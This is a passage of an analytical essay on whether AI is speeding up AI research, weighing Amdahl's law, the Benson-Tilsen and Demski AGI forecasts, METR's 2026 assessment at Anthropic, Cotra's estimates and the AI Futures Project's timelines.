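If strengths compensate, losing the weaker ability reduces performance by only 6%, so developers can ignore it and keep improving the stronger one. If each ability is necessary, improving the stronger one achieves nothing. In the middle case, progress slows if AI is bad at the weaker ability and stops if AI lacks it completely.

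Most jobs consist of several kinds of work, and an ability may be necessary for only some of them. Benson-Tilsen has an example of what happens then. A project takes 100 hours, split into parts of 50, 25 and 25, and AI speeds up only the first part. Cutting that part from 50 hours to 1 gives

speed-up = 100 ÷ (1 + 25 + 25) = 1.96

Cutting it further, from 1 hour to 0.1, gives 100 ÷ 50.1, or 2.00. The second improvement made the AI ten times faster at its part but the project less than 2% faster. However good the AI gets at the first part, the speed-up can't exceed

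limit = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI doesn't speed up

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A commenter discussing a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about coding at Anthropic applied it to software. If work other than coding took half the time and is still strictly necessary, faster coding can at most double output.

In practice, people change the shares. When code takes less work to write, a company that used to think hard and build one version of a product can build five and see which works. According to another remark in the same discussion, developers can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. Trying more things can make up for poor judgement, at least when a trial takes little effort and its result is easy to read.

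### The forecasts of Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen gave very rough estimates of a median date for AGI around 2075 and a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years. Benson-Tilsen reasoned that AGI probably needs several more big ideas about intelligence, and that such ideas come from a small number of original thinkers and often depend on one another. Some forecasters argue that AGI is likely soon because AI companies are increasing their inputs so fast. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument works only if the companies are increasing every necessary input, and that the supply of chips is growing much faster than the supply of original thinkers.

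In a comment below the 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at around 1% or 0.5%. The dialogue itself contains no new median.

Demski's forecast for 2030 started at 50–60% and finished at about 30%. Demski thinks AI can lack many human abilities and still help build something that has them, because it only needs the abilities that speed up AI research. Researchers and their AI tools can then close the remaining gaps one at a time. If an attempt fails, they can try again, whereas in AI safety there might be no second chance after the first serious failure.

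Demski also thinks that slow implementation has held back AI research for decades. A professor's plan for a new kind of AI might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to program. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try all the neglected ideas and quickly learn which were any good. For the 100-hour project, this would mean that programming was far more than half of the work.

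Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it probably wouldn't do so by much more than a factor of two. That research depends on ideas that most researchers never have even once, and ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that AI companies were working on the right problems, and if they aren't, going faster won't help. Repeated doublings on a measure of AI progress don't show that AGI is near, just as doubling the number of horses pulling a carriage from one to two to four to eight doesn't show that horses will soon pull a skyscraper.

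Demski lowered the estimate to 30% because AI companies had changed their basic training methods about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more changes before 2030 unless AI sped them up. If the companies only trained larger models, Demski would have put the chance at no more than 10%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on AI becoming a good research assistant, and others have since tried to measure whether it is one.

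### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

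The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important part of the case, including the reasons for the 80%.

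Like Epoch's index, this one would barely register a gap that all the models share. The speed-up is more informative because it happened while the best models were still far behind people on Humanity's Sixth Sense. So whatever those models lack in everyday understanding hasn't stopped them from accelerating AI research, as Demski expected.

Anthropic still has human researchers, who can notice when a result makes no sense or remember why an earlier experiment failed. METR measured people and AI working together, so its result can't show that the AI would do as well without the people.

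### How much of the work AI can speed up

We can estimate how much of the research still depends on people by working backwards from the overall speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does most of the calculation. Capabilities depend on the amount of training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all the extra growth:

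software speed-up = 2 + (old growth from compute ÷ old growth from software)

Cotra thinks software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is what this formula gives if compute used to supply between a third and a half of the growth. Software progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the middle case from the table above, in which progress is the geometric mean of the two. With experiment compute unchanged, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty gives a range of about 4 to 9, and Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

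By Amdahl's law, AI can speed up labour tenfold only if the parts of the job it doesn't speed up took at most 10% of researchers' time to begin with. So if Cotra is right, little of the day's work at Anthropic can depend on abilities that only the people there have.

This conclusion depends on the figure of 10, which is shaky. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4, the figure METR got when it included other companies' models, the same steps without the adjustment for easy discoveries give a labour speed-up of only about 2.6 to 3.2. Up to 31–39% of the work could then still depend on people.

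Staff reports are also a weak check. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead mention a METR study that measured coding speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. METR thought its numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

Time spent is also a poor measure of importance. The ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind might take up 1% of researchers' hours and still determine whether anyone builds AGI. Benson-Tilsen doubted that the research that leads to AGI would more than double in speed, and explicitly left aside how fast companies could do what they were already doing. METR's result contradicts that forecast only if Anthropic's current research is the kind that leads to AGI, which is the main thing Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about.

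### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

METR's report had a large effect on the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

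Their methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| What they extrapolate | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

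The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these methods depend on data from one company.

A missing ability would matter most for this forecast, because a company with only AI researchers would have nobody to supply it. But the data come from a period when people were there to do so. A simple model that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published in August shows how this could mislead. It assumes that the coding speed-up, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when AI can replace all the programmers. The speed-up minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts that AI will be able to replace all the programmers in May 2028.

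Now suppose that 10% of programmers' work needs something AI can't do. The speed-up can never pass 10, so it will never reach 20. But the current speed-up would still be 2 if AI did the other 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast. The speed-up would fall below the trend only later, so someone who extrapolated the trend now would have no warning.

The extrapolation of research taste has a problem closer to that of IQ tests. It places AI on a scale of human researchers. In the typical run of the full model that fits METR's figures, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. A human researcher with median taste also has the other abilities that researchers share, such as the sense to suspect a faulty set-up. GPT-6 Astra didn't show that sense in Epoch's test on real work. Someone who forecasts from taste alone has to assume AI will have these other abilities by the time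 it has excellent taste.

The 2027 forecast could still be right, because the ability might be unnecessary for AI research, or AI might acquire it by then, as models have recently done with many visual and spatial skills. But the extrapolations don't test either possibility.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and its performance on open-ended ones.

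This gap limits what we can conclude from METR's estimate, because much of the published evidence for the acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. The gap also fits Benson-Tilsen's 2023 complaint that developers optimise models for tasks that are quick and easy to score.

The chasm between models' performance on tasks that software can mark and on open-ended work is weaker evidence that a universal ability is missing. A model can practise a task millions of times if software can mark its answers, so we would expect faster improvement on such tasks even if the model lacked nothing. Many people are also bad at open-ended work. To connect the chasm with a universal ability, researchers would have to find open-ended tasks that ordinary adults manage easily, such as settling into a new household or explaining a misunderstanding between friends, and show that models fail at those in particular.

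Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. This other bottleneck lies outside the AI. A hospital might take ten years to reorganise around a system that has every human ability. Such delays would push back the dates in forecasts of AI's economic effects much more than in forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher inside an AI company.

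### Observations that would favour each side

If AI lacks a necessary ability, the speed-up in AI research should level off as researchers spend more of their time on the part AI can't do. If AI's strengths compensate, or it picks up the ability along the way, the speed-up should keep growing. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. A shortage of compute for experiments could also cause a plateau, so METR would need to find out what the researchers were waiting for.

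A company could test this more directly by having AI run some research projects alone, from choosing the question to producing the final result, while teams of people and AI run similar ones. Judges would then compare the projects without knowing which ones involved people. If the AI-only projects kept failing for the same reason, that would be good evidence that people had been supplying a necessary ability. If they did as well as the others, it would be hard to maintain that AI research needs anything the models lack.

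It would also help to know how long individual gaps last. Demski's picture of closing them one at a time looks more plausible when a weakness disappears within a few model versions, as many have in 2026. A weakness that persisted across companies and several generations, despite serious efforts to fix it, would seem more likely to need a new idea.

Benson-Tilsen has also described what would make the forecast earlier. An AI that created interesting concepts of its own would shift it a lot. Matching GPT-4 using only about ten times as much text as a well-read person gets through in 50 years would shift it "somewhat". A commenter asked whether AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, which were much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis, had changed anything. Benson-Tilsen answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate," and wrote that it would be more surprising if mathematicians started using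 concepts from the models' reasoning to build further theory.

Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, and Benson-Tilsen put it at 1%. If AGI arrives by then, that will be strong evidence for Demski's forecast, because Demski gave that outcome 30 times the probability Benson-Tilsen did. If it doesn't, the evidence for Benson-Tilsen's forecast will be weak, because Benson-Tilsen gave that outcome only 1.4 times the probability Demski did (0.99 ÷ 0.70).

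The AI Futures Project has made a riskier forecast for an earlier date. If 2028 begins without an AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that outcome will favour a forecaster who gave such an AI almost no chance of arriving by then over the project's own forecasters, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 depending on which of them we compare.
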